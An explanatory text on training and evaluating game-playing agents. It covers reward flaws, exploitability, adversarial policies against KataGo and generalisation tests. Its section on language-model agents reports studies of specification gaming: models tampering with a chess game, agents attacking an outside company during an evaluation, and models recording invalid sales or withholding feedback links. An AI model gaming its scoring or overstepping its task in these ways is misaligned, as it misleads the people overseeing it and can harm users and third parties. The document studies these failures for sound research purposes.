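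The researchers later tried this on simulated robots, with an adversary that could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode, but training failed, according to Dharna and colleagues. The adversary appeared to distinguish the agent from its partner, and it used noticeably stronger forces against the agent. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart. The two robots may have moved differently enough for the adversary to identify them from their current state.

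A designer can test for such favouritism by recording the forces applied to each robot and swapping them. If the agent does much better with the forces meant for the partner, the difference in scores came from unequal treatment rather than skill. Making the adversary choose one sequence of forces in advance and applying it to both robots should prevent the favouritism.

### Passivity

An agent that rarely attacks may be responding correctly to its payoffs, like the capture-the-flag teams that do best to stay at home, or it may never have learned how to attack. These cases can't be told apart from timeouts alone, and the agent may not be the cause of the timeouts. Nair and Karim's guided squad ran out of time in 4% of fights against the evasive opponent, 8% against the one that charges and 62% against the one that switches tactics. A general reluctance to fight would not explain such a large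 difference.

The designer can test whether the pursuer would score better by attacking than by letting episodes time out. With +1 for a capture, 0 for a timeout and −1 for the pursuer's own exit, attacking scores better on average if it leads to more captures than exits. The designer saves positions from episodes that timed out and trains a copy of the pursuer with timeouts also scored −1, so that it can't do worse by attacking than by waiting. The designer then runs this copy from the saved positions against the original, frozen evader and scores the results with the original payoffs.

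Suppose 100 such attacks produce 70 captures and 30 exits. An attack then earns an average reward of 0.40, while waiting for the timeout earns 0, so the original pursuer is undertrained. The margin of error on the capture rate is about 9 percentage points, so the attacks' advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 35 attacks succeed, the average reward is −0.30 and the pursuer is right to wait.

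A high success rate proves that a profitable attack exists, but a low one may only mean that the copy attacks badly. The designer should therefore train the copy until it stops improving, preferably more than once, before concluding that waiting is correct.

Changing the payoffs provides another check. A timeout penalty of 0.5 lowers the required success rate to 25%, so a pursuer that held back because only 35% of its attacks would succeed should start attacking after more training. If it still doesn't attack, it probably lacks the skill.

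If the pursuer waits because it is undertrained, the remedies are easier starting positions, a temporary shaping reward or weaker opponents. If waiting is the correct response, these will not help for long, because the pursuer will go back to waiting once it faces the real task. The designer must then change the payoffs or the rules, or accept that a good pursuer in this game often waits.

### Reckless attack

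An agent that attacks too often may be responding correctly to its rewards, for instance to a penalty for draws. It needs the same kind of test as a passive agent. One complication is that attacking may increase its return only because the training opponents defend badly.

To account for the opponents' effect, the designer compares attacking with waiting from the same saved positions, first against the training opponents and then against a new opponent trained to beat the agent.

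| Better choice against the training opponents | Better choice against the new opponent | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | Correct response to the payoffs |
| Attack | Wait | Training opponents are too weak |
| Wait | Wait | Agent is undertrained |

The fix for the first row is to change the payoffs if the aggression is unwanted, for the second to add opponents that punish it, and for the third to continue training. The first Generals.io agent, trained without reward shaping, may have belonged in the second row, since experienced players could fend off its early attacks.

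Aggression that looks reckless can also be good play. Dharna and colleagues report an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory. He played against Diplodocus, an agent Meta AI built for a version of the game without conversation. When Diplodocus played Germany, usually a land power, it built fleets and attacked Scandinavia while leaving its border with France weak. Most players controlling France did not attack, because they did not see a German navy as a threat.

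Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, including himself, could improve their average results by copying this opening. He still avoids it because he dislikes throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. A reward-maximising agent such as Diplodocus instead learns to take any risk that raises its average payoff, even if its results become less consistent. If consistency matters, the designer has to include it in the payoffs, for example by penalising a crushing defeat more heavily.

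The opening also depended on what the French players believed. If they learned to attack the weak border, the opening could stop being correct even if the payoffs stayed the same. One expert's impressions do not establish how well the opening would do against such players, so the table includes an opponent trained to beat the agent.

### Why an opponent can expose or hide a flaw

A flaw in the reward affects training only if the agent reaches situations where the flaw matters, and the opponent partly determines which situations the agent reaches. In Nair and Karim's experiment, the opponent charged at the squad for the first million steps, so a squad that retreated still had to fight. The next opponent kept its distance, and the reward collapsed about 600,000 steps later. A designer who had tested the reward only against the charging opponent would have found nothing wrong.

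A learning opponent can gradually cause the same change even if it isn't scheduled. The opponent may find a place where the agent's reward discourages an attack, as the wall-hugging evaders did, or it may improve until the agent can no longer win as intended and exploiting a loophole becomes the agent's best remaining option.

A flaw in the reward can also become harder to notice as the opponent learns. Suppose a pursuer mistakenly receives +1 when the evader leaves the arena, and early in training it drives the evader out in 40% of episodes. The evader then learns to stay near the centre, and the rate falls to 2%. The logs no longer show an obvious problem, but the reward is still wrong, and the pursuer may start driving the evader out again if it faces a new one that flies near the walls.

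Designers can guard against this by testing every saved version of the agent against every opponent in a fixed set. The set should include older opponents from the pool and some scripted to give the agent a chance to cheat, such as an evader that hovers beside a wall.

A stronger learner can also find flaws that weaker ones missed. Earlier agents had trained on the same NetHack task without discovering the hallucination trick. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers guessed that their agent found it because it explored more effectively, guided by a reward based on a language model's judgement of progress. A specification therefore needs new tests when the learning algorithm improves, even if earlier agents found no flaws in it.

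### Language-model agents

Language models can exploit a written task or its scoring program in similar ways. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tampered with the game when told to beat a chess engine. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that had attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

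*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured specification gaming in eight settings, three with coding tasks and five without, none of which involved an opponent. It counted an action as specification gaming if the action scored highly but the developers or users did not intend it. In a sales task, for example, a model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

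In another setting, the model works in customer service and should give every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from hostile customers than from friendly ones. This comparison separates gaming from forgetfulness, which should affect both groups. A designer could test a game agent the same way, by comparing its behaviour in two matched situations, only one of which rewards cheating.

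All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is dated.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later version gamed the specification more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

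Part of this increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. The researchers also could not determine whether the models had learned particular exploits in training or a general way of reasoning that leads to them. They did not have the leading models' training tasks and rewards, so their diagnosis is weaker than one a game designer can usually make.

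All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed the specification more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, the two Claude models gamed it at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting.

The researchers also changed the instructions for tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, giving the models permission to skip the problem or stop. This greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but left it unchanged or slightly higher in the others. Results also varied by task. When models could skip a data-entry item whose description was missing, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%.

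Forbidding the exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales task but fell less in the coding tasks. The instructions named the exact exploit, and a designer who knew about it in advance could often remove it from the task instead.

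## Measuring strength against opponents

A high win rate against training opponents shows that an agent has learned to beat those opponents, but an unfamiliar one may still beat it easily. A designer can measure its strength more reliably in four steps:

1. Choose the evaluation metric before training, and keep it separate from the training reward.
2. Report how often every ending occurs.
3. Play every agent against every other, including older versions and hand-written programs.
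4. Freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent to beat it.

The first two steps prevent shaping rewards and disputed endings from inflating the result. In the pursuit game, the designer would publish separate rates for captures, timeouts and exits by each side. Readers could then apply their own definition of a win, since definitions can differ widely, as they do in the drone studies.

### Win rates and capture times

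If an agent wins a share p of n independent games, the 95% interval for its true win rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A 60% win rate over 100 games has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points, so the agent may be barely better than its opponent. Halving the interval takes four times as many games, and an interval of ±3 points takes about 1,000. The normal approximation used to calculate these intervals fails when an agent wins every game or none, because it gives an interval of zero width. An agent that loses none of 1,000 games could still have a true loss rate of up to about 0.3%.

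This interval covers only the chance variation in the games that one trained agent played. A second training run with the same settings may produce a much better or worse agent, so comparing training methods requires several runs of each. Picking the best of many runs also overstates its strength, because its score was probably partly luck. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, avoided this by using one set of runs to choose the five best settings for each algorithm in each game, then measuring each of those settings in ten new runs.

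Average capture times can mislead if they leave out failures. As an invented example, one pursuer catches 40% of evaders in an average of 3 seconds, and another catches 90% in an average of 5. The first looks faster. But if each failure counts as the full 10 seconds of the episode, the averages are

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.2 seconds and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 seconds,

so the second pursuer is faster. Even 10 seconds is generous to the failures, since an evader that is still free at that point would take longer to catch. Reporting the share of evaders caught within 3, 5 and 10 seconds avoids having to choose a value for failures.

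### Cross-play and the limits of Elo

Cross-play, in which every agent plays every other, produces a table of win rates. The agents in each pair should play both sides equally often, because the rules may favour one side. For example, Rudolph and colleagues calculated that the first player always wins under equilibrium play in 3×3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which players cannot see each other's moves.

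Designers often summarise match results with Elo ratings, which predict each match from the difference between two agents' ratings. This works badly when agents beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If every pair plays equally often, each agent wins half its games, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts an even match for every pair, when one agent actually wins 70% of the time.

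The ratings also depend on which agents take part. If the designer adds a copy of B to the table, A's overall win rate rises from 50% to 57% and C's falls to 43%, although no agent has changed. It is therefore better to publish the whole table and to look at each agent's worst result as well as its average. Even the full table shows only the weaknesses that other agents in it exploit.

### Exploitability in a small game

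Exploitability measures an agent's result against the opponent best able to beat it. This example, with invented numbers, shows how to calculate it in a one-move version of the pursuit game. An evader runs for one of two gaps in a wall while the pursuer chooses one to guard. The table gives the pursuer's chance of a capture, which is also its expected payoff if a capture is worth 1 and an escape 0.

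| | Evader goes left | Evader goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer guards left | 90% | 0% |
| Pursuer guards right | 0% | 45% |

At equilibrium, the pursuer guards the left gap one third of the time. It then catches 30% of evaders whichever gap they choose, because ⅓ × 90% and ⅔ × 45% are both 30%. The evader also goes left one third of the time, which prevents the pursuer from doing better.

| How often the pursuer guards left | Captures if the evader goes left | Captures if the evader goes right | Exploitability |
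|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Half the time | 45% | 22.5% | 0.075 |
| One third of the time | 30% | 30% | 0 |

A pursuer that always guards the left gap would score 90% against evaders that always go left, but it is the most exploitable of the three pursuers.

Rudolph and colleagues score a pair of policies by taking the most that any first player could earn against the second policy, subtracting the least that the first policy earns against any second player, and halving the difference. If the pursuer and the evader each choose a gap at random with equal probability, the score is (0.45 − 0.225) / 2 = 0.1125. The equilibrium payoff cancels out, so the designer doesn't have to solve the game first.

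In most large games nobody can compute an exact best response, so designers train an opponent instead. The trained opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because a perfect opponent would do at least as well. If a trained evader cuts the pursuer's captures from 30% to 20%, the exploitability is at least 0.10. If the evader gains nothing, the pursuer may be robust, or the evader may have trained badly. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the designer has tried several starting points and reports how much compute each attempt used.

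### Opponent pools and prioritised sampling

An agent that trains only against the latest opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones. In the game with two gaps, the pursuer learns to guard the right gap when the evader goes right. The evader then switches to the left gap, the pursuer learns to guard that one instead, and the cycle repeats.

Two older algorithms prevent this by keeping every earlier policy. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all the previous ones. The double oracle method finds an equilibrium mixture of the existing policies, then computes a best response to it. For the three agents that beat each other in a circle, the equilibrium is to pick one of them at random before each game. This mixture wins half its games against each of the three, so none of them can exploit it. With exact best responses, the exploitability of both the average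 and the mixture eventually falls to zero. But both methods may need many policies, and each new policy requires a complete reinforcement learning run.

Large projects use a looser version, an opponent pool with prioritised sampling. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) describes the pool behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. AlphaStar's main agent trains against a pool that consists mostly of its own past versions and faces the most difficult opponents most often. A second agent, the main exploiter, trains only to beat the latest main agent and then joins the pool. League exploiters look for weaknesses across the whole pool.

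Suppose an agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and the designer samples each opponent in proportion to how often the agent loses to it. The agent then plays 7% of its training games against the first, 36% against the second and 57% against the third. If the agent starts to forget how to beat the first opponent, it loses to that opponent more often and so faces it in a larger share of games.

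Training a full league takes a lot of compute. A relatively efficient one for StarCraft II ran for 57 days on about 13,000 CPUs and 144 GPUs. Bairamian and colleagues reduce the compute needed to train the exploiter by also rewarding it for reaching positions where the frozen main agent's own value estimates are low. In Connect 4, this exploiter learned much faster than a standard one, even though these estimates were too poor to learn from alone. The extra reward may change which policy is best, but it affects only the exploiter.

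Training against a pool of opponents isn't always necessary. The Generals.io agent that topped the public ladder trained only against its current self. For play, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over training, which was consistently stronger than the latest version. However, a ladder measures strength only against the players who use it, so the top-ranked agent could still be exploitable.

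### Do game-theoretic algorithms produce less exploitable agents?

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether algorithms designed to approach an equilibrium produce less exploitable agents. They wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games with hidden information: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of Dark Hex and of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Each calculation takes under two minutes, even though players can face millions of different situations in these games.

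They compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action to increase the expected return. The best known of these is PPO. The other four used ideas from game theory:

| Algorithm | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases, usually worse |
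| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly uncompetitive, with occasional success in one game |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for games such as poker | Uncompetitive in every game |
| R-NaD | A method that converges by discouraging extreme policies | Matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases, usually worse |

The policy-gradient methods performed about equally well. All three limit how far the policy moves in one update and reward it for keeping some randomness in its choices. In the game with two gaps, the reward for randomness would discourage the pursuer from committing entirely to one side. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons set this reward too low because researchers had copied settings from single-agent tasks.

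The result does not show that policy-gradient methods are always less exploitable. Four of the five games are similar, and each family of game-theoretic algorithms has many variants that the study did not test. Preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The search for good policy-gradient settings also started with a randomness reward that earlier work had found effective in such games, which may have given these methods an advantage. Still, a designer with limited resources has good reason to try a carefully tuned PPO before building a league.

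### Adversarial policies in simulated sports

An adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular agent play badly. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such policies against simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty takers from Bansal and colleagues. The attacker played against a victim whose policy was fixed and learned with PPO, using only its own reward. It often won by moving in strange ways that made the victim perform badly.

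Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, point out that this approach works as intended only if the attacker's gain is the victim's loss. Many games break this condition, for example by penalising both players for a draw or by adding intermediate rewards. Their attacker therefore maximises

V_attacker − V_victim,

the difference between the two players' expected returns. If one tactic earns the attacker 3 and the victim 2, while another earns them 2 and −1, an attacker that considers only its own return chooses the first. Guo and colleagues' attacker chooses the second, because the difference is 3 instead of 1. In a zero-sum game the two methods are equivalent, since the difference is simply twice the attacker's return.

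The gap was largest in StarCraft II, where the new attacker won 98% of games and the older method won 31%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the game's intermediate rewards, which an attacker can collect without harming the victim much.

To test how the attacks worked, they then removed the attacker from the victim's observations. The table gives the share of games that the victim won or drew.

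| Game | Older attack: victim sees it | Older attack: victim blind to it | New attack: victim sees it | New attack: victim blind to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 45% | 97% | 14% | 94% |
| Blocking | 48% | 97% | 26% | 98% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 65% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| Sumo, four-legged "ants" | 91% | 95% | 86% | 87% |
| StarCraft II | 64% | 98% | 2% | 24% |

In the shootout and the blocking game, the victims did far better when they could not see their opponent, so the attackers had been winning mainly by confusing them.

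In the ant sumo game, the new attack exploited a rule that counted a match as a draw if a player fell out of the arena without touching its opponent. The attacker learned to jump out, so blinding the victim made almost no difference. The attacker avoided defeat in about 88% of matches but won few, and roughly three quarters must have been draws. The win rate alone would not have revealed this tactic. The remedy is to count such a fall as a loss rather than to retrain the victim.

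In the other games, retraining did help. After training against the new attacker, the StarCraft II victim avoided defeat in 89% of games against it, compared with 4% for a victim retrained against the older attack. But these tests used only existing attackers, so they do not show whether an attacker trained afterwards could beat the retrained victims.

### Two attacks on KataGo

The victims in the simulated sports were not especially skilled, and stronger ones might have resisted attack. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

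The first attack exploited passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas that KataGo dominated. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points, because under the scoring rules its scattered stones prevented KataGo from claiming those areas. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, which means its network chose moves without looking ahead.

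Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the same attack lost all 1,000 test games. They describe the patched program as about as strong as the original, but it won 456 of the 1,000 games the two played without search. That shortfall is larger than the margin of error, so the patch probably weakened the program slightly.

A second attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, encouraged the program to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This attack worked with and without the patch, and its success rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more positions before each move.

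| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | None | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates are uncertain by more than 10 points, but KataGo is already far stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

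Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The attacker did not learn to play Go well, and human amateurs beat it. Its wins over KataGo are therefore evidence that it found a specific weakness, since a generally stronger program would have beaten the amateurs too. A Go expert on the research team learned its method from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

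KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before it lost the ring. An exploiter like that of Bairamian and colleagues, which earns extra reward for positions its opponent rates as bad for itself, would have earned little of that extra reward from this attack.

### Did the passing attack exploit only the rules?

Some observers objected that the first attack exploited a scoring convention rather than a weakness in KataGo. People playing Go agree at the end of the game which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under that convention KataGo would have won, and a human might reasonably have passed in the same position. On this view, KataGo had learned or been configured to pass as people do.

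Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. The network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and the rules used in these games were at least as common in its training as any other set. KataGo therefore lost under rules it was trained and configured to use.

The reply is sound if the question is whether KataGo played the specified game correctly. But KataGo's developer estimated that these rules made up only a few per cent of the training data, rising to perhaps 10% or 20%, so the network had less practice with them than the reply might suggest. The first attack is also weak evidence about KataGo's skill at Go as people normally play it. The ring attack is much stronger evidence, because it captures stones that KataGo should have saved under any of the usual rules.

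### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo searching 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against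 each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
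| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not recapture, because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. The network's input lists the moves this rule forbids, so it contains the information needed to avoid the mistake.

Cross-play during the nine rounds made KataGo look more robust than it was. With a modest amount of search, each version typically beat every attacker from earlier rounds. But the elongated-ring attacker, which was trained separately, beat the final version with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version. To a human, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to resist particular shapes without learning the general principle.

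The defences did make attacks take more compute, and some new attacks failed when KataGo searched further. Tseng and colleagues found that resisting any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding a new one. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and that population methods such as PSRO might find such weaknesses during training. PSRO performed poorly in the study by Rudolph and colleagues, which is a reason for caution, although those games were much smaller than Go and involved hidden information.

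Training a new attacker for every defended version is slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that trains no opponent. It searches for a varied set of game situations in which a finished agent performs badly, and it works with any type of agent. However, an opponent may not be able to create those situations in a normal game, so a designer who finds one still needs to train an attacker from the usual starting position.

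## Testing under new maps, rules and goals

A policy that performs well against new opponents, including adversarial policies, may still fail when the game changes. A designer can change the map or the physical parameters, such as the size of the arena or the evader's top speed. The designer can also change the rules, such as by letting the pursuer leave the arena and return, or the success condition, so that the same events count differently. Each change needs its own test, because if two are made at once, it is unclear which one caused a fall in the win rate.

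A change of success condition is unusual because a trained policy normally cannot observe it. In a larger arena, the pursuer observes larger distances and can react to them. If the success condition changes from "touch" to "touch slowly", the pursuer's observations stay the same, so it flies the same approach and makes contact at the same speed. The episode then continues after contact, which the pursuer has never experienced because contact always ended the episode in training.

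### The swap test

A designer can find out how much a success condition matters by training one agent under condition A and another under condition B, then testing both agents under both conditions. Invented results for the pursuit game show how to interpret the four agent-and-condition pairings.

| Pursuer trained on | Captures when tested on "touch" | Captures when tested on "touch slowly" |
|---|---|---|
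| Touch | 90% | 25% |
| Touch slowly | 80% | 70% |

The 65-percentage-point drop for the pursuer trained on "touch" overstates the harm done by its training, because a slow touch is harder for any pursuer, and even the one trained for it succeeds only 70% of the time. Comparing the two pursuers under the same condition removes the difference in difficulty. Training on the wrong condition lowers success by 70 − 25 = 45 points under "touch slowly", but by only 90 − 80 = 10 points under "touch". A designer who doesn't know which condition will apply should therefore train this pursuer on the stricter one.

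If the two pursuers score about the same in each column, the success condition hardly affected what they learned, perhaps because a pursuer that chases from behind makes slow contact anyway. If the pursuer trained on "touch slowly" does worse in both columns, the strict condition probably gave it too few successes to learn from, and the pursuer needs easier starts or a temporary shaping reward.

The table also helps check the scoring program. Every slow touch is also a touch, so no pursuer should score higher on "touch slowly" than on "touch" against the same evader, except by chance.

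An evader trained under "touch slowly" may learn that fast contact is harmless and stop dodging it. If each pursuer is tested only against the evader it trained with, the results in the table will reflect both the pursuer's skill and the evader's habits. The designer should freeze evaders trained under both conditions and fill in a separate table for each.

Retraining an agent for every new rule, as in the AlphaZero chess experiments, means that each agent is tested only under the rules it trained on. The results show how a rule changes good play, but not how well an agent trained under the old rules plays under the new ones.

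### New maps and physical parameters

*AMBUSH* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests pursuers that are slower than the evader in 10 by 10 metre arenas with obstacles. It proposes a planner in which some pursuers hide while others herd the evader towards them, and compares it with baselines including a reinforcement learning agent. Capture required a pursuer to be within a set range of the evader and have a clear line of sight.

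Chen and colleagues trained the learning agent with a capture range of 0.8 metres and describe its performance at 0.4 metres as near-optimal. They call this exceptional generalisation, but they plot the result without giving a number. In the same paragraph, they report that every baseline except a geometric one was strongly sensitive to capture range, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about the agent.

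Capture range is part of the success condition as well as a physical parameter, but halving it from 0.8 to 0.4 metres is a mild change. The pursuer has already learned to fly towards the evader, and it only has to keep doing so to get closer. Adding a speed limit at contact would require it to brake instead.

The agent performed worse under other changes. It had trained against an evader 1.6 times as fast as the pursuers. Its capture rate fell from 70% at lower speed ratios to 40% at ratios above 1.8. It succeeded in all five trials on two maps, but in only one of five on a third map, which was not used in training.

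Chen and colleagues attribute the last result to poor generalisation. But the unseen map was also harder, since an analytic method that needs no training succeeded in 100% and 40% of trials on the first two maps and only 20% on the third. The figures are also very rough because each setting had only five trials. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%.

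*Equilibrium Policy Generalization* can distinguish a hard map from a weak policy because it computes the best possible play on each map. In its street game, two pursuers succeed if at least one gets adjacent to the evader within 128 steps. A dynamic programming algorithm works backwards from the capture positions to find the fewest steps the pursuers need to force a capture. The learned pursuers trained on 152 graphs against the optimal evader, with the optimal pursuers' moves as a guide.

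The test used ten unseen graphs, including a 10-by-10 grid and the streets around Times Square and the Eiffel Tower, with 500 chases on each against the optimal evader.

| Pursuers | Success rate across the ten graphs |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% on every graph |
| Learned | 60% to 100%; above 90% on six graphs |
| Always take the shortest path to the evader | 2% to 100%; 17% or less on eight graphs |

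The optimal pursuers always succeed, so the learned pursuers' failures are not due to maps that make success impossible. Some of the failures may not be due to unfamiliar maps either, because the learned policy could also fall short of the optimum on its training maps. Against the optimal pursuers, a learned evader lasted between 77% and 97% as long as the optimal evader.

The learned policy receives the shortest-path distance from every street corner to every player. When the researchers supplied map coordinates instead, performance on new graphs dropped sharply. A distance of three steps means the same thing on every map, but the same coordinates may mark a junction on one map and a dead end on another.

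A new map can also change the success condition by accident. The researchers tested the pursuers on larger versions of eight maps, with 616 to 1,074 nodes and double the resolution. Each step then covered about half the real distance, so requiring pursuers to get within one step of their target would have meant coming twice as close. The researchers counted a capture at two steps instead, which kept the real task roughly the same. Success rates ranged from 54% to 99%, similar to those on the smaller maps.

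### A stricter success condition

In another test, the same researchers changed only the success condition, requiring both pursuers to be adjacent to the evader at once. They did not retrain the learned pursuers or recompute the optimal ones. On a map of Singapore, the learned pursuers' success rate fell from 78% to 49%. The optimal pursuers, which had been computed for the old condition, fell from 100% to 4%.

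The perfect pursuers probably did so badly because their calculation ends the chase once one pursuer is adjacent, so the other has no reason to close in. A policy that fits one success condition more exactly may be less useful under another.

On the ten test graphs, the learned pursuers kept between 40% and 94% of their successes under the stricter condition, while the optimal pursuers kept between 2% and 29%. These percentages are shares of each policy's earlier successes, so the learned pursuers' actual success rates were lower. On the map of the Bund in Shanghai, for example, they succeeded 60% of the time under the original condition and kept 66% of those successes, so their success rate under the stricter condition was about 40%.

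This experiment is half of a swap test because it trained no pursuers on the stricter condition. The results therefore do not show how much of the fall such training could have prevented. On the Singapore map, even perfect pursuers could not guarantee a capture under the stricter condition.

### Rules and physics: hide-and-seek

An older OpenAI experiment shows how much a learned strategy can depend on the details of the rules. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any was visible, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received this reward. Neither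 team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
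| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it. The designers had also penalised leaving the play area but had not prevented it, and some hiders fled behind a shield of boxes.

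Running the frozen seekers without the airborne push would show how much they rely on it. Training them further under the corrected physics would show whether they can find a legitimate replacement.

Baker and colleagues instead tested whether the agents' hide-and-seek skills helped with new tasks. They trained these agents further on five tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents first trained to explore unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at remembering how many boxes had moved out of sight.

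The fifth task, building a shelter around an object, seems closest to what the hiders had practised. The hide-and-seek agents reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch, but learned more slowly. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse. Their shelter-building may therefore be a routine that works only as part of hiding, rather than a general skill. The differences were small, and most comparisons used only three training runs.

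### Telling the agent its goal: XLand

An agent can respond to a new success condition immediately if it receives the condition as an input and has learned to use it. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind agents trained this way in XLand, a simulated 3D world for one to three players. A goal consists of simple relations, such as being near something, seeing it, holding it or standing on it. The designer can negate these relations and combine them with "and" and "or". In hide-and-seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is that the seeker does not see it. A player receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is true.

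The agents trained on 700,000 different games over five generations. The training system kept adjusting task difficulty, and each generation learned partly from the best agent of the previous one. The researchers then tested the agents on tasks excluded from training, including 42 written by hand.

The final agent obtained some reward in 95% of the automatically generated test tasks. This is a generous measure, because satisfying the goal for a single step is enough. A human could not solve the remaining tasks either, usually because they required the other player's cooperation. On the hand-written tasks, the agent averaged 585 points. An episode lasts 900 steps, so the best possible average is at most 900, and the agent achieved at least 65% of it.

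In capture the flag, which no agent had played in training, players had to bring both flags to their own base. The fourth-generation agent could reach the enemy flag but often failed to find its way back, and opponents often tagged it. The fifth-generation agent usually brought the flag back. In another task, the agent had to keep a ball off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly picked up the ball and dropped it, collecting reward while the ball fell. The fifth-generation agent usually threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body. Both methods satisfied the goal as written, so a new goal can introduce a new loophole even when the agent follows the instruction.

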